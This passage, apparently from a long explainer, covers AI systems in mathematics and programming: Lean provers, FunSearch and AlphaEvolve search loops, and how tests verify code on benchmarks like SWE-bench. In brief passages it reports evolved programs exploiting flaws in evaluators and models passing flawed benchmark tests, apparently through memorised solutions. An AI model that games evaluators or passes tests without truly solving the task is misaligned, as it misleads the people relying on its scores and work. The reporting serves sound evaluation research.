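When Nexus failed, its best outlines often left the whole difficulty in one unproved step that merely reworded the theorem. Others relied on "known results" that did not exist. A hurried human reader might have accepted either, but an outline with a gap did not count as a proof in Lean.

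### When the translation matters again

Mistranslations are harmless in training, but in research an apparent discovery may prove the wrong statement. Before attempting a conjecture about an integer sequence, Nexus had to prove the sequence's first few terms from its Lean definition. People reviewed the results afterwards.

Provers can also help find these errors. DeepMind maintains a public collection of mathematical problems in Lean, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors have corrected 291 faulty statements in it. The project runs AlphaProof on new submissions, because a surprisingly easy proof or disproof often means the translation is wrong. Moalla and colleagues found several more errors this way. The Poincaré conjecture has been known to be true for two decades, but their system disproved the collection's version because the formal statement lacked a hypothesis.

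### General models that write Lean

*Formal Conjectures* also compares AlphaProof with general language models on 100 statements with known answers. Half are research results, and most of the rest are simple tests of definitions. Four are impossible to prove as written.

| System | Proved |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 1,000 simulations | 43.1% |
| AlphaProof, 16,000 simulations | 48.7% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, development version | 66% |
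| GPT-5.6 Luna, single answer without Lean | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Lean tools | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5, single answer without Lean | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools | 68% |

Access to Lean more than doubled the score of GPT-5.6 Luna. This is good evidence that a predictor can do much better in a loop with an exact verifier, although the loop also gives the model error messages, more attempts and more time.

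The design of the loop matters too. Moalla and colleagues built a simple loop called h1, in which the model makes small edits, sees Lean's response to each, and can search Mathlib. Using Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems. An earlier loop, which rewrites the whole proof after every round of feedback, solved 18 with the same model and budget. Without the tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments of a proof, h1 solved 49.

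In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, matched AlphaProof's score on the 100 statements for at most about 30 cents per problem. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 problems in the full Putnam collection. Some of these models may have seen solutions to old Putnam problems in training, but GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the 2026 Olympiad, so it could not have trained on solutions from that contest. h1 also beat the full Nexus system on five of six Erdős statements, using the same Gemini model at lower cost. Nexus kept an advantage on the sixth, problem 125, where Lean timed out on all 16 of h1's attempts.

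A mathematician no longer needs a specialised prover to get formal proofs, but these results do not mean that AlphaProof's kind of training has become unnecessary. Moalla and colleagues note that most leading models are black boxes, and such models may well have been trained with feedback from Lean too. The same tools can also translate existing research into Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a group of agents that formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines of Lean.

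*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) found that general models with a few basic tools settled 147 of the 492 OEIS conjectures, at up to 50 dollars per attempt. Nexus had proved 44, but that count includes only conjectures that people had confirmed were correctly translated and new, so the two counts may not be fully comparable. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians.

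Problems that mathematicians have worked on for decades are much harder. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open conjectures that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of 300 dollars for each attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. With more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over 220,000 dollars, GPT-6 Astra raised its count to five. One of these was a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, and the model disproved it. It also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without settling any.

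## How did FunSearch and AlphaEvolve find new constructions and algorithms?

Lean accepts or rejects a finished proof, with no partial credit for an attempt that almost works. Many other problems ask for an object, such as a large set or a tight packing, and a short program can score each attempt. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, released in December 2023, uses these scores to steer a language model towards better attempts. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) describes how FunSearch set a record on the cap set problem.

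### Checking a cap set

The problem concerns strings of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a *line* if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024) gives the example 0221, 1212 and 2200. A *cap set* is a set of strings that contains no line, and the question is how large such a set can be. Mathematicians know the exact answer only for strings of up to six digits.

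Any two strings determine the third string on their line. Where the two agree, the third has the same digit, and where they differ, it has the remaining one. A checker therefore only has to go through pairs, and a set of 512 strings has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 of them. For each pair, the checker works out the third string, which takes eight steps when the strings have eight digits, and looks it up in the set. If the third string is never there, the set is a cap set. The check takes about a million elementary steps, which a laptop can finish in about a second.

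Finding such a set is far harder. There are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ strings of eight digits, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are around $3^{1600}$ candidate sets. This 764-digit number is roughly the number of ways to choose 500 of the strings.

### How FunSearch searches

FunSearch looks for a short program that generates the 512 strings, instead of asking the language model for the strings directly. People write two parts of this program, which stay fixed. The `evaluate` function returns the size of a set if it is a cap set and nothing otherwise. The *skeleton* builds the set. It calls a `priority` function to give every string a number, sorts the strings by that number and goes down the list, adding each string that does not complete a line with two strings already chosen.

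Only `priority` changes during the search. The first version returns zero for every string. If the strings are listed in numerical order, the skeleton then selects the $2^8 = 256$ strings that use just two of the three digits. The largest set known before FunSearch had 496 strings.

The skeleton never adds a string that completes a line, so even a nonsensical `priority` function yields a valid cap set, though usually a small one. No program the language model writes can produce a false record, even if it crashes or scores badly.

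FunSearch used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and kept it *frozen*, meaning that its weights didn't change. In each round, Codey received two earlier versions of `priority`, the worse one labelled v0 and the better v1, followed by the first line of an empty function labelled v2. Codey filled in v2, and an evaluator ran the result. FunSearch discarded programs that crashed, took too long or returned an invalid set, and stored the others with their scores.

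To choose the two earlier versions, FunSearch groups programs with identical scores into clusters and picks cluster $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

FunSearch chooses the best cluster nearly every time when $T$ is small, and chooses weaker clusters more often when $T$ is large. Within a cluster, it favours shorter programs.

The programs live on separate *islands*, and both examples in a prompt come from the same island. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. This keeps the whole search from getting stuck in one dead end. The experiments used about a million samples from the model, typically with 15 copies of the model sending programs to 150 evaluators.

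### What FunSearch found

FunSearch matched the best known cap sets for strings of three to seven digits and found one with 512 strings of eight digits. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest size, $c_n$, grows with $n$. They measure this by the *capacity* $C$, the smallest number such that $c_n \le C^n$ for every $n$. The new set shows only that $C$ is at least $512^{1/8} \approx 2.181$, weaker than the previous bound of 2.2180. Better bounds come from *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set of 792 strings that raised the lower bound to 2.2184.

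The researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated the 12 positions in each string as four groups of three, with a symmetry inside each group. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which left far fewer candidates, and FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2194 and then 2.2202. The 2.2202 bound comes from a set of 237,984 strings that a program of a few lines generates. The best upper bound on $C$ is 2.756, so most of the gap between the two bounds remains.

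FunSearch also worked on *online bin packing*. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must place each in a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. "First fit" uses the first bin with enough room, and "best fit" uses the fullest bin that has room. The table shows the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound on the number any packing needs.

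| Rule | OR1 benchmark | OR4 benchmark | 5,000 random items | 100,000 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

The evolved rules typically put an item in the fullest bin only if it fits very tightly. Otherwise they put it where it leaves more space, which avoids small gaps that no later item could fill. The evaluator can count the bins exactly for any list of items, but a rule that does well on some lists may not do well on others. Tests on new lists suggest that the rules generalise. The rule that FunSearch developed on lists of 5,000 random items did even better on lists of 100,000.

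### How much did the language model contribute?

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes experiments that change one part of FunSearch at a time. The goal was a symmetric admissible set of 3,003 strings, and each version had five runs.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| FunSearch | 2 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 |
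| One island | 0 |
| Only the original prompt, without evolution | 0 |
| No skeleton | 0 |
| StarCoder, an open model for code, instead of Codey | 0 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 |

With only five runs, the difference between two successes and one or none could be chance, so the sizes of the sets are more informative. The versions without evolution and without the skeleton fell well short, while StarCoder still found sets large enough to beat the old capacity bound. Random edits never came within 240 strings of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs. According to figures Davis obtained, FunSearch's best run began 1,161 strings short. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, and it found the full set after 1,732,100.

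The evaluator was the same in every row, so the gap between Codey and random edits measures how much Codey's learned prior helped. The row without evolution bears more directly on whether a loop can lift a predictor above its unaided ability. In that version, Codey generated every program from the original prompt, and the evaluator only picked the best one. Feeding high-scoring programs back to the model worked much better, and training can't explain the difference because Codey was frozen.

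The supplement also compares FunSearch with a conventional solver for logical constraints. The researchers ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. The solver found the smallest of five admissible sets, and it found the next two with constraints that a mathematician had designed by hand. FunSearch found four of the sets without added constraints, and the fifth by using the symmetry from its own earlier program.

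A run with two million samples would cost an estimated $800 to $1,400. If the cap set runs cost about the same, each of the four successes cost $28,000 to $49,000 in computing.

Davis objects that we can learn little from the results about the model's grasp of mathematics, because nobody told the model what problem it was working on. This is slightly overstated. According to the published description, the prompt kept the skeleton's title line, "Finds large cap sets", but left out the evaluator and the code that builds the set, so even a superhuman mathematician in Codey's place would have had little chance to use its knowledge. Davis also gives Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, almost all the credit for using the symmetry, and asks how many other problems the team had tried without success.

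These are fair points about credit, but they don't weaken the results, which anyone can check. The first point supports the view that an evaluator and a search can produce new mathematics using a generator with little knowledge of the problem. Codey contributed a prior over plausible code, and random edits were a poor substitute for it. Davis also expected FunSearch to be one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics, but the results of its successor, AlphaEvolve, have proved him wrong.

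### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced a much more general version of the same loop.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function of up to 20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to evaluate a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors at once |
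| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| What the model sees | earlier programs | earlier programs with their results, instructions and relevant papers |
| Scores | one | one or several |

AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The models usually wrote edits, each giving a piece of existing code and its replacement, so they didn't have to repeat a long file to change one line.

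Evaluation can happen in stages. A new program first runs on small or easy cases, and only promising programs go on to slower ones. This makes a slow check practical, because most bad candidates never reach it. Using several scores can help even when only one of them matters. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to work in different ways, which gives the model more varied examples to build on.

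Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. For example, in a packing problem of the same kind as Wei's eleven hexagons, it shortened the side of the outer hexagon from 4.000 to 3.942. Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure, for instance to improve how its data centres schedule jobs.

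### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices the usual way takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64.

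AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method uses. A program can multiply larger matrices by applying the method to blocks within blocks, and the saving compounds with each level. For matrices with about a million rows, which take ten levels of 4×4 blocks, AlphaEvolve's method needs about 19 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

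In any such method, step $r$ multiplies a weighted sum of entries of the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries of the second. Each entry of the result is then a weighted sum of these products. Let $u_r(a)$ be the weight of entry $a$ of the first matrix in step $r$, $v_r(b)$ the weight of entry $b$ of the second, and $w_r(c)$ the weight of product $r$ in entry $c$ of the result. The method is correct if, for every choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$,

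$$\sum_{r=1}^{48} u_r(a)\,v_r(b)\,w_r(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the product } ab \text{ belongs in } c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each matrix has 16 entries, so there are $16^3 = 4{,}096$ equations with 48 terms each. Checking them all takes less work than checking the 512-string cap set.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the weights, starting from a standard method that adjusts them little by little to reduce the errors in the equations. This method produces weights like 0.4999997, which satisfy the equations only approximately. The evaluator therefore rounds every weight to the nearest whole or half number before checking. A computer can add and multiply these numbers without rounding error, so if the rounded weights satisfy the equations, they do so exactly. Over 15 rounds of changes, the program gained features that help its weights pass this check, including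 random noise and a penalty for weights far from whole or half numbers.

The score combined the smallest number of multiplications found with the share of random starts that reached it. A program could therefore improve its score by reaching the same number more reliably, even without finding a smaller one. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix from 66 to 63. For two 3×3 matrices, it only matched the best known count of 23.

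Novikov and colleagues call the 48-multiplication method the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) report in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar method for complex numbers in November 2024, so the claim to be first is open to question.

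*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, June 2025) improved on AlphaEvolve's version by removing the complex numbers. Certain changes of coordinates turn one correct method into another with the same number of multiplications, and the three mathematicians found a change that made all the weights ordinary fractions. The resulting method works in any number system that allows division by two.

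In their 2026 paper, Dumas and colleagues searched the same family for a version that loses less accuracy to rounding. The bound on its error grows with matrix size $n$ as about $n^{2.335}$, compared with $n^{2.628}$ for their first version. They believe it is the most accurate known method among those that use fewer multiplications than the usual method for large matrices. AlphaEvolve's search had not favoured methods that were accurate or used few additions, because its evaluator measured neither.

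### Sixty-seven problems

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and a fourth researcher ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on the best known results for several. The researchers also report the failures, including problems they tried only briefly, which partly answers Davis's question about selection. Preparing a problem typically took a few hours at most. The researchers acknowledge that experts could probably have found some of the improvements by conventional methods.

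For most problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an object rather than programs that build one directly. Calling a language model takes far more computation than checking one graph or packing, so a system that calls the model for every candidate makes little use of the fast check. Each evolved program instead receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. It can try millions of candidates in that time, all from a single call to the model. Early programs make large improvements to crude objects, and later ones make fine adjustments.

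The team compared models on a problem about a non-negative function $f$. The task is to find the largest constant $C$ for which every such function satisfies

$$\max_{-1/2\le t\le 1/2}\int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx\;\ge\; C\left(\int_{-1/4}^{1/4} f(x)\,dx\right)^{2}.$$

Any function $f$ gives an upper bound on $C$. If $f$ is a step function with steps of equal width, the integral on the left changes linearly between a finite number of values of $t$, so a program only has to compute it at those values.

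A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 times as much per unit of input and 30 times as much per unit of output, so the cheap model cost less overall. It beat the published bound for a few dollars, but it did not find the most elaborate constructions for a harder problem about Nikodym sets. For every point of the space, a Nikodym set contains a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. Using only the expensive model sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheap one, possibly because the cheap model's odd suggestions added variety.

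Hints from people made a large difference. In a plane of $q^2$ points, AlphaEvolve at first found Nikodym sets that left out only about $q\log q$ points. After the researchers told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$, which is far more when $q$ is large, it found such sets. The evaluator could already check these sets before the hint, so the hint must have helped by changing what the model proposed. The researchers also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt.

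### What does a passing construction prove?

The cap set of 512 strings proves that the largest cap set has at least 512 strings, but it doesn't rule out one with 513. Likewise, AlphaEvolve's best step function lowered the upper limit on $C$ in the inequality above from 1.5099 to 1.5053, but the best proven lower limit was 1.28, so the true value could lie anywhere in between. When AlphaEvolve only matches a known record, the record may be optimal, or the search may have missed something better. Finding out which is true takes a separate proof, as it did for the Korean tour.

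Checking objects one at a time also can't establish a formula that covers infinitely many of them. Georgiev and colleagues met this problem with Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In the finite version, three-dimensional space has $p^3$ points for a prime number $p$, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. They scored each program on the sets it built for many large primes. One program pointed to a construction for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, with a size of at most

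$$\tfrac14 p^3+\tfrac78 p^2-\tfrac18 .$$

For $p = 13$ this is 697 of the 2,197 points.

The evaluator could confirm the sizes only for the primes it tried. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, derived the formula and a proof from the program. The researchers checked the formula against the computed sizes, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean, confirming the result for every prime in question. The new bound has the same first two terms as the old one and is only slightly better.

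The researchers had to check the proofs in four and five dimensions by hand. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. The construction was close to a published one that AlphaEvolve had not been given. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers simplified the idea and obtained a better result themselves.

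*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve on open conjectures where even a perfect score would prove little. One was Rota's basis conjecture. A basis of an $n$-dimensional space is a set of $n$ vectors that together span the space. The conjecture states that the vectors from any $n$ bases can be arranged in a square grid so that each row is one of the original bases and each column is also a basis. A computer can easily check a completed grid. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that repair a faulty grid through small exchanges, and Bérczi tested them on difficult cases in up to 13 dimensions.

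Bérczi's runs typically produced more than 5,000 candidates each. The conjecture covers every dimension, so he presents the results as algorithms and new conjectures, without claiming a proof. He scrambled each test case in several ways and usually counted the worst score, to keep programs from relying on accidental features such as label order. Georgiev and colleagues also saw programs exploit flaws in the evaluators.

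### Do simpler methods work as well?

AlphaEvolve combines many components, and its successes don't show which of them are necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, asks for another batch and repeats this a few times. Unlike FunSearch, it doesn't favour high-scoring programs when choosing which to show.

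AlphaEvolve isn't public, so the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same kind. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same basic problem descriptions and $20 per problem. The table gives five of the nine results, along with AlphaEvolve's published results.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Repeated batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
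| Constant $C$ above | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and repeated batches did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these results are weak evidence that the simple methods are better, but good evidence that the extra machinery adds little at this budget. Repeated batches also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems, but AlphaEvolve was far ahead on the sphere problem. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, and nobody has run the simple methods on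 that scale, so the gap doesn't show that evolution made the difference.

FunSearch needed evolution, whereas here independent guessing did almost as well. The most likely reason is that the newer model is more capable. Codey wrote small functions and was given almost no information about the problem, while Gemini 2.5 Pro can write a complete optimisation program on its first attempt, which leaves less for the evolutionary loop to improve. This explanation is a guess, because the problems also differ. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, gives some evidence that an evolutionary loop can make up for a weaker model. It beat AlphaEvolve's published score on a circle-packing problem with three models at its normal budget, and with a fourth, the small open model gpt-oss-20B, after 50 extra rounds.

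Gideoni and colleagues also tested what happens when the evaluator is noisy. The systems had to design programs that call a small language model several times to answer questions from a mathematics contest. The small model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and each program was scored on only about a hundred of them, so a program could come first by luck. The winning programs scored more than ten percentage points lower on the following year's contest. Part of this drop was probably due to harder questions, but asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about five points. A search for cap sets doesn't have this problem, because counting the same cap set always gives the same size.

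People's choices about the set-up often mattered more than the search method. In packing circles, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known score in three runs out of three with its standard prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one out of three with a bare description of the problem. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had improved the published record only from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods had stopped there. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs searched a larger class of functions that were also easier to optimise. With the same budget of 20 dollars, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482.

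## How well do tests verify a program?

When FunSearch looked for cap sets, the quality of its programs didn't matter as long as the resulting set passed the check. In most software the program itself is the product, and it has to work on inputs that nobody has tried yet. Programmers usually check it with *unit tests*. A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer its author expects. This Java function finds the midpoint of two whole numbers, and two unit tests follow it:

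```
static int midpoint(int low, int high) {
    return (low + high) / 2;
}

assert midpoint(2, 8) == 5;
assert midpoint(10, 20) == 15;
```

Both tests pass. Running them takes well under a millisecond, and writing them requires knowing only that 5 is halfway between 2 and 8. But the function is wrong, because Java's `int` type has 32 bits and can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647. If both inputs are 2,000,000,000, their sum wraps round to a negative number, and the function returns −147,483,648.

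### What can a finite set of tests prove?

Around 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Two 32-bit inputs have $2^{64}$ possible combinations of values. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years, so any practical set of tests covers a tiny part of them. If a program is wrong on one input in a million, a thousand random tests miss the bug 99.9 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of catching it requires about three million tests. Random tests would expose the midpoint bug almost at once, because about half of all pairs of positive 32-bit numbers have a sum that is too large, but people tend to test with small, round numbers.

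For some kinds of program, though, passing a finite set of tests proves the program correct. A *sorting network* is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. By the *0–1 principle*, a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every sequence of numbers. So $2^8 = 256$ tests are enough to verify a network with 8 inputs, whereas testing every order of eight different numbers would take 40,320.

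A faulty network for three inputs shows why. It compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3, so it turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, with the 2 wrongly ahead of the 1. If every number in the input that is at least 2 is replaced with a 1, and every smaller number with a 0, the input becomes 1, 1, 0. The network turns this into 1, 0, 1, with the same two positions out of order. This works for any network because the replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparison still puts the values in the corresponding places. Any input that a network fails to sort therefore yields a sequence of 0s and 1s that it also fails to sort.

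The proof relies on knowing that the program is a sorting network. An ordinary program could pass the same 256 tests and still mishandle the number 17.

### Writing programs against tests

Programming contests were an early setting for generating code with tests. A contest problem comes with a few example inputs and outputs, and a judge runs each submission on a larger set of hidden tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described a DeepMind system that sampled a huge number of programs for each problem and ran them on the examples, which fewer than 1 percent passed. AlphaCode grouped the programs that passed by how they behaved on further inputs and submitted at most ten from different groups. In simulations of ten contests on the website Codeforces, it finished on average in the top 54 percent.

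Passing the examples alone is weak evidence that a program is correct. In one problem, the program must decide whether a given string can be produced by typing another one and pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. The example contains four yes-or-no answers, so a program that guessed at random would pass one time in 16. Larger sets of tests can be weak too. In earlier collections of contest problems, 30 to 60 percent of the programs that passed every test were wrong. Li and colleagues generated additional tests for their own collection and reduced this to 4 percent.

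Current systems also use the results of the tests to write better programs. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe a method called GenCorrect, which they used on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each, awards partial credit for subtasks and allows 50 submissions per problem. GenCorrect works on each problem in five rounds:

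1. The model writes up to 200 programs, and the system discards those that do not compile.
2. The system groups similar programs and picks one from each of up to ten groups.
3. The judge runs these ten on the hidden tests and returns a score for each subtask.
4. The model receives the best scores so far and three of the earlier programs, and starts the next round.

Before the contest, the models trained on solutions to some of 22,000 collected problems. They first learned to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions by a stronger model (fewer for the larger of the two models). The smaller model then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded each program that earned full credit. The table shows the smaller model's results on the 2025 problems, where a gold medal required 438.3 points.

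| Stage | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Before contest training, one program per problem | 130 |
| After imitating the stronger model | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 |

Training on passing programs added only 11 points, while testing and revising during the contest added 177. Tests probably also contributed to the 150 points from imitation, since the stronger model was likely trained on similar rewards. The learned prior mattered a great deal even with many attempts. When the judge scored 200 independent programs per problem and kept the best result on each subtask, the model got 272 points before contest training and 461 after.

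The kind of feedback also seems to matter. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives no partial credit, so the judge reports only whether a program solved the problem. The five rounds raised the small model's ICPC result only from 8.6 to 9.4 problems out of 12. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail gives the model less information than the IOI's subtask scores.

In August 2026 a larger model scored 535.4 points on that year's IOI problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The model ran during the contest, with the same time limits and number of submissions as the contestants and no internet access. The run was unofficial, and the model used far more computing power than the contestants had, up to 760 GPUs.

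OpenAI's system had already beaten adult experts in July at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). One problem took it about three hours and several failed attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports gold-medal performance at both the 2025 IOI and the 2025 ICPC finals for an open model with only 30 billion parameters.

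Programming contest organisers write a precise problem statement and then design tests to catch programs that are wrong or too slow. Passing those tests is good evidence that a program is correct. Most software has neither a precise problem statement nor such thorough tests.

### Repairing real software

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. Its *patch*, or change to the code, must pass two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't damaged the rest of the project.

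The best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 85 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

The projects' developers wrote most of these tests to accompany specific fixes, which other developers also read before accepting them. They did not intend the tests to judge every possible patch on their own. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes the tests as necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass them but a passing patch may be wrong. Other studies support the claim that a passing patch may be wrong, but cast doubt on the claim that a correct patch must pass.

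### Wrong programs that pass

The simplest way to find wrong programs among those that passed is to add tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which added tests to HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises that Stroebl and colleagues later used. A language model writes inputs for each exercise, and a program alters these to produce many more. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), EvalPlus multiplied the number of tests by about 80 and lowered measured success rates by 13.6 to 15.3 percent on average.

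In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) searched for errors in the patches that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. For each patch that passed the hidden tests, a language model tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the human fix would pass. Counting patches that failed such a test as wrong lowered the score from 85.0 to 58.2 percent, so nearly a third of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix. Some of them may still be acceptable, because a human fix can behave in ways that the bug report didn't specify.

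Some errors come from running too few of the existing tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that leaving out test files that the human fix had not changed noticeably inflated the benchmark's scores. But it also found wrong patches that passed all the developers' tests.

Project maintainers consider more than whether code passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code). They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and were not told whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, so maintainers' judgments vary a good deal. After allowing for this,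 they would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not check. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and the models could not revise their patches after a review as a human contributor would. The study shows that passing the tests did not reliably predict acceptance, but it does not show how often current models could satisfy a maintainer after some discussion.

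### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the problems.

Some tests required details that the bug report did not mention. In one case the human fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name, so any patch that solved the problem without a function of that name failed. Other tests checked unrelated work. One human fix addressed three bugs in a mathematical function, and its tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one.

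The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the collection, and OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 failed only 15 percent of all the problems, so it must have passed at least seven of the flawed ones. One likely reason is that it had memorized some of the solutions. The projects are public, and every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible. While working on one, it recalled that a later version of the software had added a setting called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the bug report did not mention.

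OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious problem and judged 249 of the 731 public problems broken. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that cover too little of the requested feature, which lets incomplete work pass. This was the engineers' main objection to 9.4 percent of the public problems, compared with 4.1 percent in the parallel review.

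### Proving a program correct

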